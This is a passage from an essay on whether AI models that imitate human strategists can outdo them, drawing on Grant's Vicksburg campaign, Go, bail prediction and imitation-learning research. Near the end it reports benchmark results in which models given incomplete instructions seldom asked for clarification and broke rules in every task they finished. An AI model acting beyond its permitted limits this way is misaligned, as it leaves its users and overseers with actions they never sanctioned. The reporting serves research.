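Voting among people who all face the same question is only one way for an imitator to do well. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists several others, including one that depends on people writing mostly about subjects they know. A model that gives the typical answer to each question will therefore answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, which no single person can do.

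A model that imitates several experts can beat the best of them, even at a temperature of 1, if each expert writes more often about what he knows. Suppose one officer is right about supply 90 percent of the time and about politics 50 percent, while another is the reverse. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right 70 percent of the time. If each writes 80 percent of the texts in his stronger field, a model that imitates them will be right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent of the time. If they write equally about both fields, it will be right 70 percent of the time, and if each writes 80 percent of the texts in his weaker field, 58 percent.

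Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give the general condition for two experts, a and b. A plain imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's average score on a question, g is the chance that he is the one who answers it, and E is the average over all questions. The expert who knows more about a question has to be, on the whole, the one who writes more about it.

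They tested this with facts about invented people and places, so that a model could not already know the answers. In one experiment, each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20 percent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20 percent at a temperature of 1. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

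Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts that different experts knew. These were much harder. A larger model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing method, but it answered more than 60 percent correctly when it could write out the intermediate step. A strategist often has to combine knowledge like this, as when an engineer knows that a bridge is weak and a scout knows that the enemy's guns must cross it. So a model might identify a possibility that neither of them saw, provided that both wrote down what they knew.

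All these experts were simulated, and the experimenters decided how often each wrote outside his field. Cunningham warns that on some subjects, such as conspiracy theories and partisan politics, the people who write most may be the least accurate. Strategy probably has some of this problem. A quartermaster knows more about wagons than a general does, but people print and reprint the general's memoir, which also discusses wagons.

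### When everyone makes the same mistake

A vote cancels errors only if people make different ones. If 11 independent advisers are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 75 percent of the time, and with 101 advisers it is right about 98 percent of the time. But if a shared belief makes each adviser right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 11 is right 25 percent of the time and the majority of 101 about 2 percent. Adding advisers then makes the majority less accurate, and lowering the temperature of a model that imitates them has the same effect.

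Most doctrines help in some situations and mislead in others. Suppose that in 80 percent of situations each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, and in the other 20 percent the doctrine they all learned misleads them and each is right only 20 percent of the time. Each adviser is then right 60 percent of the time overall. But a majority vote, however many advisers take part, can't be right more than about 80 percent of the time, because the majority is almost always wrong when the doctrine misleads them.

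Shared error affects numerical estimates in the same way. Imagine that three scouts put an army of 50,000 at 18,000, 40,000 and 70,000. They are wrong by about 21,000 on average, but the average of their estimates is wrong by only about 7,000. If all three had talked to the same misinformed farmer and said 15,000, 18,000 and 21,000, averaging would leave an error of 32,000. When n people's errors are equally large and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as good as that of

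n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand writers are worth about five.

Strategists may share errors because they attend the same academies and business schools and read the same books. In the years before 1914, officers in most of Europe's armies believed strongly in the offensive. American companies bought unrelated businesses in the 1960s partly because so many others were doing it, and many later sold them. Writers also copy one another, as some did with Robert Kennedy's memoir, so extra documents may add few independent opinions.

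A model that imitated President Kennedy's advisers at a low sampling temperature would have recommended against the trade that helped end the Cuban missile crisis, though we can't be certain that their advice would have failed.

Felipe Csaszar and colleagues debate whether AI can do better than a human committee. Csaszar expects it to simulate panels of experts and combine their views without the social frictions of real groups, which would remove some causes of shared error, such as deference to a senior colleague. However, if one model simulates all 11 experts, they may share a crucial assumption even when they disagree in tone. Their errors are likely to have more in common than those of 11 people with different careers, because the model learned to simulate all of them from the same text.

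### What a split vote can reveal

Teppo Felin thinks aggregation is the wrong aim. Gius found that disagreement among judges predicted startups' success, and Felin takes this as evidence that disagreement is often a sign of value, because an advantage comes from seeing something others don't.

To see why that matters for imitation, suppose ten judges score two startups from 0 to 10. One gets a 5 from every judge, and the other gets five 10s and five 0s. Both average 5, so anyone who looks only at the average will treat them alike, but Gius's result suggests betting on the startup that divided the judges. A plausible economic reason is that if everyone can see that an idea is good, many companies will pursue it and compete away the profit. A company pursuing an idea that half of the experts find absurd may have the market to itself.

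This is a good objection to consensus but a weaker one to imitation. A user who asked a well-trained model for a hundred separate opinions at a temperature of 1 could see the opinions fall into two camps, though a low temperature would hide the split.

Knowing that experts disagree doesn't reveal who is right, either. An investor can back 30 startups that experts disagree about and do well if two of them become enormous, but a general can try only one plan. The disagreement among Grant, Sherman and Halleck after Grand Gulf showed that the decision was difficult, but not what to do. Disagreement may also just mean that the evidence is poor, as it did when the scouts gave three different numbers.

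### Opponents who can predict the vote

In chess, both players see the whole board, so a good move usually remains good even if the opponent expects it. The chess result depends on this feature, which war and business often lack. Many strategic moves work only if the other side doesn't expect them.

Suppose a commander can defend only one of two roads, and past commanders in his position chose the northern road 60 percent of the time. An attacker who knows this will take the southern road and get through 60 percent of the time. If a model picks the defender's road at a temperature near zero, it will choose the northern road every time, and an attacker who has the same model will always get through. The defender's best policy is to pick a road at random with equal odds, which limits the attacker's chance of getting through to 50 percent, whatever the attacker knows.

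Companies that ask the same model for its most probable advice could run into similar trouble by all entering the same market. Some strategy scholars raise a related objection that a tool available to everyone can't give anyone a lasting advantage. Csaszar replies that the internet was also becoming widely available in 1995, but Amazon and Google built lasting advantages on it because they foresaw better than others what it made possible. That reply depends on foresight that rivals lack, though, and every rival can get the same most probable advice from a shared model.

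Raising the temperature would make the model less predictable, but it would also bring back the blunders that the low temperature removed. A good strategist varies among strong moves and avoids weak ones, however popular they are. To imitate that, a model would need more than a count of how often people chose each move, because the count can't distinguish strong moves from popular ones.

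## Selecting for good judgment by reputation, by result or by reward

A model that imitates all strategists alike learns what they commonly do, whether or not it works. Its developers and users can try to favor better judgment by selecting choices according to who made them or how they turned out, or they can stop imitating people and reward the model for good results. In strategy, the information these methods need gets scarcer in roughly that order. There are many famous generals but fewer campaigns with clear results, and nobody can run a campaign twice.

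### Asking for an expert

The easiest way to select for good judgment is conditioning, which means asking a model for text of a stated kind. A model trained on the games of both grandmasters and beginners can learn how they differ, so a user who says that the player is a grandmaster should get better moves.

Conditioning on reputation helps only to the extent that reputation tracks skill. A chess rating summarizes many games, but a general's fame may rest on two or three campaigns, and partly on luck. Suppose skilled generals choose the better course 70 percent of the time and ordinary ones 50 percent, and the two are equally common. A model that imitates all of them equally is right 60 percent of the time. If only skilled generals became famous, asking for a famous general's answer would raise that to 70 percent. If some became famous by luck, and only 60 percent of famous generals were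 skilled, it would rise only to 62 percent.

A named expert also comes with his own errors, such as Grant's low estimate of Pemberton's force.

Developers can avoid relying on fame by estimating each person's skill from the recorded choices. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without ratings or results. They assume that each situation has a best way to act, which a demonstrator follows some of the time, and that he otherwise acts at random. Demonstrator i then chooses action a in situation s with probability

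π_i(a | s) = ρ_i · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i) / N,

where π* is the best policy, N is the number of possible actions and ρ_i is his skill, from 0 to 1. If the middle of three roads is best, an officer with a skill of 0.9 takes it 93 percent of the time and one with a skill of 0.1 takes it 40 percent of the time. Training adjusts the skills and the best policy together until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. People who act at random seldom agree, so officers who often agree with one another get high skill estimates, and their choices then count for more in working out the best policy.

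The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 percent on average. In one of them, six people of varying ability had steered a robot arm to put a nut on a rod. Across different mixtures of these people, robots trained with skill estimates succeeded about 66 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the best plain copying method. But with data from all six people, the two methods tied at 78 percent.

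Beliaev and colleagues also tested their method on chess endgames from Lichess. They divided the players into five groups by rating and gave the model each game's group, but not which groups were better. The estimated skills were in the right order. The lowest group scored 0.9207 and the next 0.9274, but the top two scored 0.9328 and 0.9329, so the method could barely distinguish good players from the best ones.

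Skill estimates helped most when demonstrators were good at different things. In a simulated test with three tasks, each demonstrator was expert at one and acted correctly only 10 percent of the time on the others. The best demonstrator scored 0.58 out of 1, and the model scored 0.80. When all three were expert at everything, the model scored 0.89, slightly worse than their 0.94.

Assuming that errors are random is a serious problem for strategy. Officers who learned the same bad doctrine agree with one another, and this method would count their agreement as skill. Nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers opposed trading away the missiles in Turkey, so his willingness to make the trade would have lowered his estimated skill. Beliaev and colleagues list more complex kinds of error as future work.

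### Asking for a success

A user can ignore reputations and ask for a plan that worked. If the model has learned how often each action leads to each result, it will answer according to Bayes' rule:

p(action | result) ∝ p(action) · p(result | action),

where ∝ means "is proportional to." An action can get a high probability because it often produces the result or because people often try it. The size of its losses when it fails doesn't enter the formula.

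Suppose a bold strategy gains 10 with a probability of 20 percent and otherwise loses 5, for an average of −2, while a cautious one always gains 2. Suppose also that the record is complete and contains equally many cases of each. A user who asks for a payoff of 10 will always get the bold strategy, because only that strategy ever gained 10, and will lose 2 on average. The user would do better to request no particular payoff, because a plain copy of the record chooses each strategy half the time and averages 0.

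The results are better if the user asks only for a gain of any size. The bold strategy then gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the cautious one 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the model gives the bold strategy 17 percent of the time and averages about +1.3. But this depends on how often people write about each strategy. If the bold strategy appeared in print 18 times as often as the cautious one, as in the earlier example, the model would respond to the same request with the bold strategy 78 percent of the time and lose about 1.1 on average.

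Asking for a success therefore has much the same effect as survivorship bias, because it excludes the failures in a complete record and leaves the user with the kind of sample a biased record would have contained.

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem with a method called Decision Transformer. It trains a model to predict what a recorded player did, given the situation and the total reward the player went on to collect. A user then asks for a high reward and carries out the predicted actions. The method did well on standard tests, but luck played little part in most of them. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a small gambling game in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average, though one of these sometimes gives 1 as well. When the user asks for a reward of 1, the model takes that gamble a third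 of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the model correctly predicts what players who received 1 did.

They also proved when such a request can be relied on. Given unlimited data, a model trained this way will consistently reach a goal z if and only if

p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, z),

where the s's are situations and the a's are actions. In words, learning that someone reached the goal must not change your estimate of how the world responded to what he did. A payoff of 10 fails this test. Bold strokes work 20 percent of the time in general, but 100 percent of the time among people who got 10.

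The remedy is to ask for a good average result instead of a good individual result. Paster and colleagues train a network to sort recorded games into groups that help predict what the player did but not how the world responded, so that the groups reflect choices and not luck. They then label each game with its group's average result and train the imitating model on those labels. In the example, every bold attempt would be labeled −2, including those whose result was 10, so a request for 2 would always produce the cautious strategy.

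In the gambling game, this method earned the full reward of 1 every time. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it won about 80 percent of its games, while the model given a win directly as its target won about 60 percent. Giving that model 20 times as much data made no difference.

The averages are only useful if each group contains many cases. A computer can play thousands of games of 2048, so good and bad luck even out, but a campaign like Vicksburg might be alone in its group, and the average would then be Grant's actual result, luck included. The method also needs a model that can predict reasonably well how the world responds to an action, and in war that ability is a large part of the judgment the method is supposed to extract.

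Someone using an ordinary chatbot could ask for the plan that works best on average instead of the plan that worked. This is a better request, but the model's answer can only be as good as its estimates of the averages, and writers seldom report them.

### Learning from what defendants did

The alternative to choosing whom to copy is to train on results. Millions of times a year, American judges decide whether to jail a defendant until trial, based on a prediction of what he would do if released. A model that copied their rulings would learn whom judges jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) instead trained an algorithm to predict crime. In one simulation, following its predictions would have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no increase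 in crime.

Judges may care about more than total crime, so an algorithm could appear to beat them merely by ignoring their other aims. But violent crime fell as well, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

The harder problem was that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers addressed this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90 and strict judges release 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judges' 90, whose later behavior is on record, and have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If the remaining 80 committed fewer crimes than the strict judges' 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did.

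Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the same near-random assignment in New York City and found that correcting for the unseen results made an algorithm's predictions more accurate. But jailing fewer people means releasing some whom the judges jailed, and lenient judges' decisions don't always show what those people would do. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may be ineligible for bail, so no judge ever releases anyone like them. Researchers can estimate the results in such cases, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

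This study is the clearest example here of learning something from results that copying decisions would not teach. Nobody has repeated it with generals, because governments don't assign similar armies at random to bold and cautious commanders, and a war has no simple yes-or-no outcome like whether a defendant commits another crime. Some business decisions suit this method better. A venture capital firm could assign pitches to its partners at random and learn from the more generous partners' investments how the companies that stricter partners reject tend to do.

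### Imitation, reward and search in Go

Games allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train the same kind of program with and without rewards. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network only to predict human experts' moves in the board game Go. It predicted the expert's move in 55 percent of positions. Without looking ahead, it also won 97 percent of its games against GnuGo, an older program that does search ahead. So imitation alone can produce competence, at least in a game whose written record includes every move and everything the players could see.

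AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that later beat the champion Lee Sedol, began in the same way. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how its developers trained a network on 30 million positions from human games. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and made moves more likely if they came from games it won. The reward-trained copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the network that had only imitated people. Without searching ahead, it also won 85 percent against Pachi, the strongest freely available program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 percent against Pachi.

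The full program also searched ahead by considering promising moves, following the likely replies, and estimating who would win from the positions it reached. The search worked better when the imitating network suggested the moves than when the stronger, reward-trained one did. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while reward training concentrates on a single best one. A model of strategic writing might likewise be more useful for listing options than for choosing among them, provided something else can evaluate them.

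Evaluating positions was difficult even in Go. AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict the winner from positions in human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorized the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The developers fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself. The errors were then 0.226 and 0.234. A library about Vicksburg has the same flaw as the human games, because all its books describe one campaign with one result, and nobody can generate millions more campaigns to train on.

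In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compared it with a network of the same design trained on human moves. The human-trained network was better at predicting experts' moves and the winners of professional games, but it was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and came to prefer some that no one had known.

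Search accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength. A larger version had a rating of 5,185 when it looked ahead and 3,055 when it just played the move its network favored, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games out of four. A general can look ahead too, but he can't predict his army's position after a day's march as exactly as the rules of Go determine the board after each move.

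Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then reveal their moves at the same time, is closer to real strategy. Meta's 2022 program Cicero, which combined planning and reinforcement learning with imitation of human players, scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. A program that learns Diplomacy only by playing itself can learn habits that human partners don't share, and a player without partners usually loses. Imitation may therefore remain necessary wherever success depends on other people's cooperation, even if rewards do more to improve play.

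Developers of the leading language models of 2026 train them in AlphaGo's original order, with imitation first and rewards later. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean determines whether an attempt succeeded, as the rules did in Go. In the debate published by Csaszar and colleagues, Jessica Hullman notes that training with rewards usually keeps a model fairly close to what it learned in pretraining, since larger changes tend to make its behavior less stable. She wonders whether models trained this way could ever be radically original. The new proofs suggest that they can be, at least where a program can check the answers.

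### Could strategy be made verifiable?

Felipe Csaszar argues that scholars should build something for strategy like the proof checker Lean. A learning system needs a signal that shows whether it is improving, and he considers the lack of one the main obstacle to AI that can do strategy. He proposes three sources for this signal. Models could predict things that soon become known, such as how a company's share price will react to an announcement or how a new product will sell. Experts could rate a model's plans against human plans for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Researchers could test models for qualities they would want in a chief executive, such as knowledge of the business and the ability to reason about causes.

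Share prices provide plentiful, quick feedback, because companies make thousands of announcements and investors respond almost at once. But the price on the day of an announcement reflects what investors expect, which may be wrong. If investors in the 1960s approved when companies bought unrelated businesses, a model rewarded for their approval would have learned to recommend purchases that many companies later reversed. Product sales are a more reliable measure, but they have the same gap as the bail records, because a product that a company decides not to launch has no sales.

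Expert ratings bring back the problem of reputation, because someone has to choose the experts. US Army researchers did this when they scored officers by how closely those officers agreed with successful ones. The experts also rate plans before anyone has tried them, so they can judge only how a plan looks. Csaszar wants models' plans to beat human plans on these ratings, but a model could do that by becoming more persuasive without being right more often.

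Even a measure that everyone accepts may leave out something important. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to surpass demonstrators of uneven quality without combining several measures into a single score. The model practices until it beats the demonstrations on each measure, which for a simulated spacecraft landing might include distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. If the model is better on every measure, it doesn't matter how much weight the demonstrator would have given each. For Grant's campaign, a designer might list casualties, days and rations. But Grant also worried that a retreat would hurt the government politically, and a model trained without that measure could learn to retreat whenever doing so saved lives and food.

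The spacecraft could practice only because it had a simulator. Csaszar also recommends realistic simulations, and these could supply the millions of cases that history doesn't. The difficulty is that a simulator of war or business contains its designer's beliefs. Suppose that in a simulated Vicksburg, marching inland gains 10 if Pemberton reacts slowly and loses 5 if he reacts quickly, while waiting for Banks always gains 2. If q is the probability of a slow reaction, marching is better when

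10q − 5(1 − q) > 2,

which is when q is above about 47 percent. A designer who sets q at 40 percent will train a model that waits, and one who sets it at 55 percent will train a model that marches. Both models will have learned perfectly from their simulated campaigns, and even a billion more would tell them nothing about the real Pemberton. Designers can vary q from one simulated campaign to the next, which teaches a model to cope with several kinds of opponent, but they still have to decide how common each kind is.

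Enough real cases would settle such questions, but the number needed depends on how close the alternatives are. If the bold strategy succeeded 40 percent of the time, it would average 1, compared with 2 for the cautious one. By a common rule of thumb, telling two averages apart takes about 4σ²/d² cases, where σ is the standard deviation of the results and d is the difference between the averages. Here that comes to 216 attempts at the bold strategy, all under the same conditions. After that many attempts, opponents would probably have learned to expect it, and the conditions would have changed.

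Csaszar partly accepts this. For now, he recommends using AI where people can check the outcome and feedback comes quickly, and keeping human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. Under that advice, a person would still make the decision at Grand Gulf.

His proposal is more promising for the predictions that go into a decision. Grant needed to know when Banks could reach Port Hudson, how much food the countryside held and how many men Pemberton had, and within a few months someone could have checked all three. An army makes thousands of estimates like these in a war, far more than the number of campaigns it fights, so a model could learn from its mistakes. A model trained this way might well have estimated the size of Pemberton's force more accurately than Grant did.

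## Acting on copied judgment in a live situation

When Grant gave up Grand Gulf, he knew things about his army and the country ahead that he never wrote down, including some he probably couldn't have put into words. His decision depended on those facts, so someone trying to command an army by his example may not manage without them, even though someone predicting his next letter often can.

### The scouts who never appear in the dispatches

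Suppose a general attacks only when his scouts report a weak enemy. They do so half the time, and he wins 90 percent of his attacks. His dispatches describe the attacks and the results but never mention the scouts. A model trained on them learns that he attacks on half of all days and usually wins. In command, it attacks as often as he did, but blindly, so half of its attacks hit a strong enemy. If attacks on a strong enemy win 20 percent of the time, the model wins

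0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55 percent.

Over 100 days, the general fights 50 battles and loses 5. The model that copies him also fights 50 but loses about 22, and it stays in camp on half the days when the enemy is weak. Training on more dispatches wouldn't help, because the model already predicts them as well as anyone could without the scouts' reports.

The damage is smaller if the dispatches contain a clue, such as the enemy's campfires, which might correctly indicate his strength 80 percent of the time. The model then attacks on 80 percent of the days when the fires suggest weakness and on 20 percent of the other days, and wins about 68 percent of its battles. At a temperature near zero, it attacks only when the fires suggest weakness, and wins 76 percent. A better record and a low temperature both help, but the model still does worse than the general.

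*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a similar example from driving. Drones filming a highway record each car's speed and position, but not the tail lights that the driver behind is watching. In the paper's simplified version, the driver scores 1 and a perfect copy of his recorded behavior scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

They also prove exactly when copying is safe. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and let X be the action, Y the result and Z some set of recorded facts that the copy can use. Copying is guaranteed to match the demonstrator if and only if, for some choice of Z,

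Y is independent of X given Z, once the arrows leaving X are removed.

This condition requires that nothing missing from Z influence both the choice and the result. If the general attacked only on days when he had slept well, and his sleep had no effect on the battle, his copy would win as often as he did without knowing how he slept. Skeptics of imitation therefore have to show that strategists leave out facts that affected the outcome, as Pemberton's slowness did.

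The condition is strict because it covers every situation that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that a copy can sometimes succeed without meeting it, such as when the record includes an intermediate result through which the action has all its effect. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the earlier history of each demonstration to correct for facts that only the expert saw. These methods need assumptions about what caused what, and nobody has drawn a causal diagram for military memoirs.

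### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A model that imitates people can also fail because its training data includes too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from video showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian appears on the road, the light is off and the model doesn't brake. A model trained with the dashboard hidden has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

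They found this pattern in simulated control tasks and video games, where showing the model its previous action made it perform worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Models that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's driving better than models that couldn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the usual form of this error the copycat problem, because the model learns to repeat whatever the demonstrator just did.

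Military papers contain many signs of decisions already made. An army usually collects wagons before it advances, as Grant's did, so a model could predict marches well from requests for wagons. But a commander who hasn't yet decided whether to advance has ordered no wagons, and a model that relied on this clue would advise him to stay where he was. Testing the model on letters it wasn't trained on would not reveal the problem, since the clue works just as well there.

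De Haan and colleagues propose training a policy for each guess about which facts the demonstrator was using, then finding the right guess by asking him or by trying the policies and comparing their rewards. Language models have an advantage over the driving models here, because their training text includes many explanations that armies gather wagons in order to march. A model may still fail to use this knowledge when it advises someone.

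### When a model treats its own order as evidence

A model that writes an order then has that order in front of it as it continues. In the dispatches, an order to attack was good evidence that the enemy was weak. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that a model trained to predict such records will go on treating the order as evidence after writing it itself. For the scouts example, the two ways of reasoning are

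P(weak | attack) = 1, and P(weak | do(attack)) = 0.5,

where "do" means that the model chose the action without the general's information. The first is right for someone reading the general's dispatches. The second is right for a model in command. Using the first, the model predicts a 90 percent chance of victory, when the true chance is 55 percent. Its later orders may be worse than the attack itself, since it has no reason to keep a reserve or guard the road back if it takes the enemy to be weak.

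Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effect with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The model imitates the expert without having that information. Whenever it plays a machine, it updates as if the expert had chosen that machine, which multiplies the odds that it is the best one, rather than any given other, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A loss should cut those odds to a third, but the two updates together double them.

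In two of the three sample runs, the model settled on a bad machine, and in one of those it won only 5 times in 20. When the model learned only from payouts and not from its own choices, it ended up mostly on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often the problem occurs, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that generates "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper without enough information to identify the author. Authors' names in text are usually correct, so once the name is there, the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

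The paper's second problem concerns the model's future actions. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any hand that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other hand loses. The best opening is therefore a diamond, followed by two more. But if the model has learned from people who played at random, only a quarter of those who opened with a diamond won, and heart openings are twice as common as diamond openings among winners. A model asked for a winning game will therefore open with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then have played the other two diamonds correctly.

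Marching inland from Grand Gulf may have been a move that works only if several more good decisions follow. A model trained on commanders who usually made those later decisions badly would avoid the march, even if the model could have made them well.

Making the model larger or giving it more demonstrations fixes neither problem, because it is predicting the demonstrators correctly. Ortega and colleagues' solution is to have an expert who knows the hidden facts say what he would do after each action the model takes. This requires a living expert, and they describe learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results also works, without an expert. In the card game, each round of retraining on the model's own wins doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, from 1:2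 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on.

The leading models of 2026 have also trained on their own actions, so they should be much less prone to these errors than a model trained only by imitation, at least in tasks whose results a program can check. Ortega and colleagues also note that the effect is negligible when the situation reveals most of what the expert knew. A model given a full intelligence report would have most of that knowledge.

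### How small errors accumulate

A model that sees everything the general saw and copies him almost perfectly can still drift into situations he never faced. Suppose it sends the wagons to the wrong town, and the army runs short of food. The general never made that mistake, so he never had to feed an army there, and his papers contain little guidance on what to do. The model is then more likely to make another error.

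Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

J is the total loss over T steps, with the loss at each step between 0 and 1. π is the copy, π* is the demonstrator, and ε is how often the copy errs in situations the demonstrator met. If the demonstrator is a general, the copy errs 1 percent of the time, and a campaign has 20 decisions, the result depends on how far each error's effects spread. If each error added a loss of 1 at its own step and had no further effect, the copy's total loss would be 0.2 higher than the general's on average. If the first error added a loss of 1 at that step and every later one, the total would be about 2 higher. Over 40 decisions it would be about 7 higher, so doubling the length of the campaign would nearly quadruple the extra loss.

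The obvious remedy is to show the expert the situations the copy gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces a method called DAgger that does this. The copy acts, the expert says what he would have done in each situation it reached, and the copy trains on his answers before acting again. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the copy reaches and u is the most loss one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterward. In driving, u is usually small because a good driver can steer back to the middle of the lane. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the method gains nothing. Strategic decisions are by definition hard to reverse, so u tends to be large for them. If a copy of Grant had marched his army into a trap, putting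 Grant himself in command the next morning might not have saved it.

For years researchers took the squared term as a basic weakness of copying from records. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it often isn't. They study copies trained with the logarithmic loss, the one used in pretraining, and prove that with probability 1 − δ the copy's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

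8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n.

R is the range of possible total rewards, |Π| is the number of different rules the model could have learned, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula because the proof bounds the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a whole demonstration. That chance shrinks as n grows, however long the demonstrations are. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with the number of steps, so the shortfall can grow linearly but not quadratically. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

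This is a serious answer to the claim that imitation must fail over a long campaign. A war that ends in a single victory or defeat suits the formula, because R then stays fixed. But the result requires the demonstrator to always act the same way in the same situation. If he acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the number of steps in the worst case. A model that has learned from Grant, Halleck and Sherman without knowing which of them it is copying faces something much like randomness. The result also requires the model to use largely the same parameters at every step, which language models do, and to be able to represent the demonstrator's rule. For example, a model that never receives the scouts' reports can't represent the rule "attack when the scouts report weakness."

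When that last condition fails, errors can multiply again, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). The paper proves that this can be avoided in principle, but that efficient methods can improve on next-token prediction only up to a limit. In strategy, the formula's n is also small, because it is the number of campaigns, not the number of books about them.

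### Whether models notice what is missing

People who expect imitation to work reply to the scouts example that the model can ask for the missing information. A person who took over the general's command would ask where the enemy was before attacking, and plenty of text describes officers doing so. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether models do this, though mostly on puzzles and office or software work.

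Models are good at noticing missing information when a researcher raises the possibility. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions such as "Who was the president?", which has no single answer without a year. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when simply asked the questions, they typically answered more than 95 percent of the time, and even the best asked for clarification in only about 5 percent of cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. The models were already old (the best were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but the last finding is worrying for strategy. A commander's staff might give a model a thick file on the campaign that lacks the scouts' report, and the amount of material could make the model less likely to ask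 for the report.

Newer models still have some of this weakness. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the rules in 48 computer tasks. They tested models including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek v4 in 20,160 runs across four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The models succeeded 76.5 percent of the time with full instructions, 19.4 percent without the background information and 12.5 percent without a stated goal.

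When the rules were missing, the models finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but they broke a rule in every task they finished, so none counted as a success. This scoring is harsh because nobody had told the models the rules, but they seldom asked what they were allowed to do. They asked for clarification in roughly a tenth of incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses and in about a quarter with the fourth, so how often they ask depends heavily on the software around the model.

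Knowing that a fact is missing is also easier than knowing which one. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models on problems with one to four missing facts. In logic problems, the models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked the right pair more than 40 percent of the time. They often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. The models were given a list of facts to ask about, however, and Grant had no such list.

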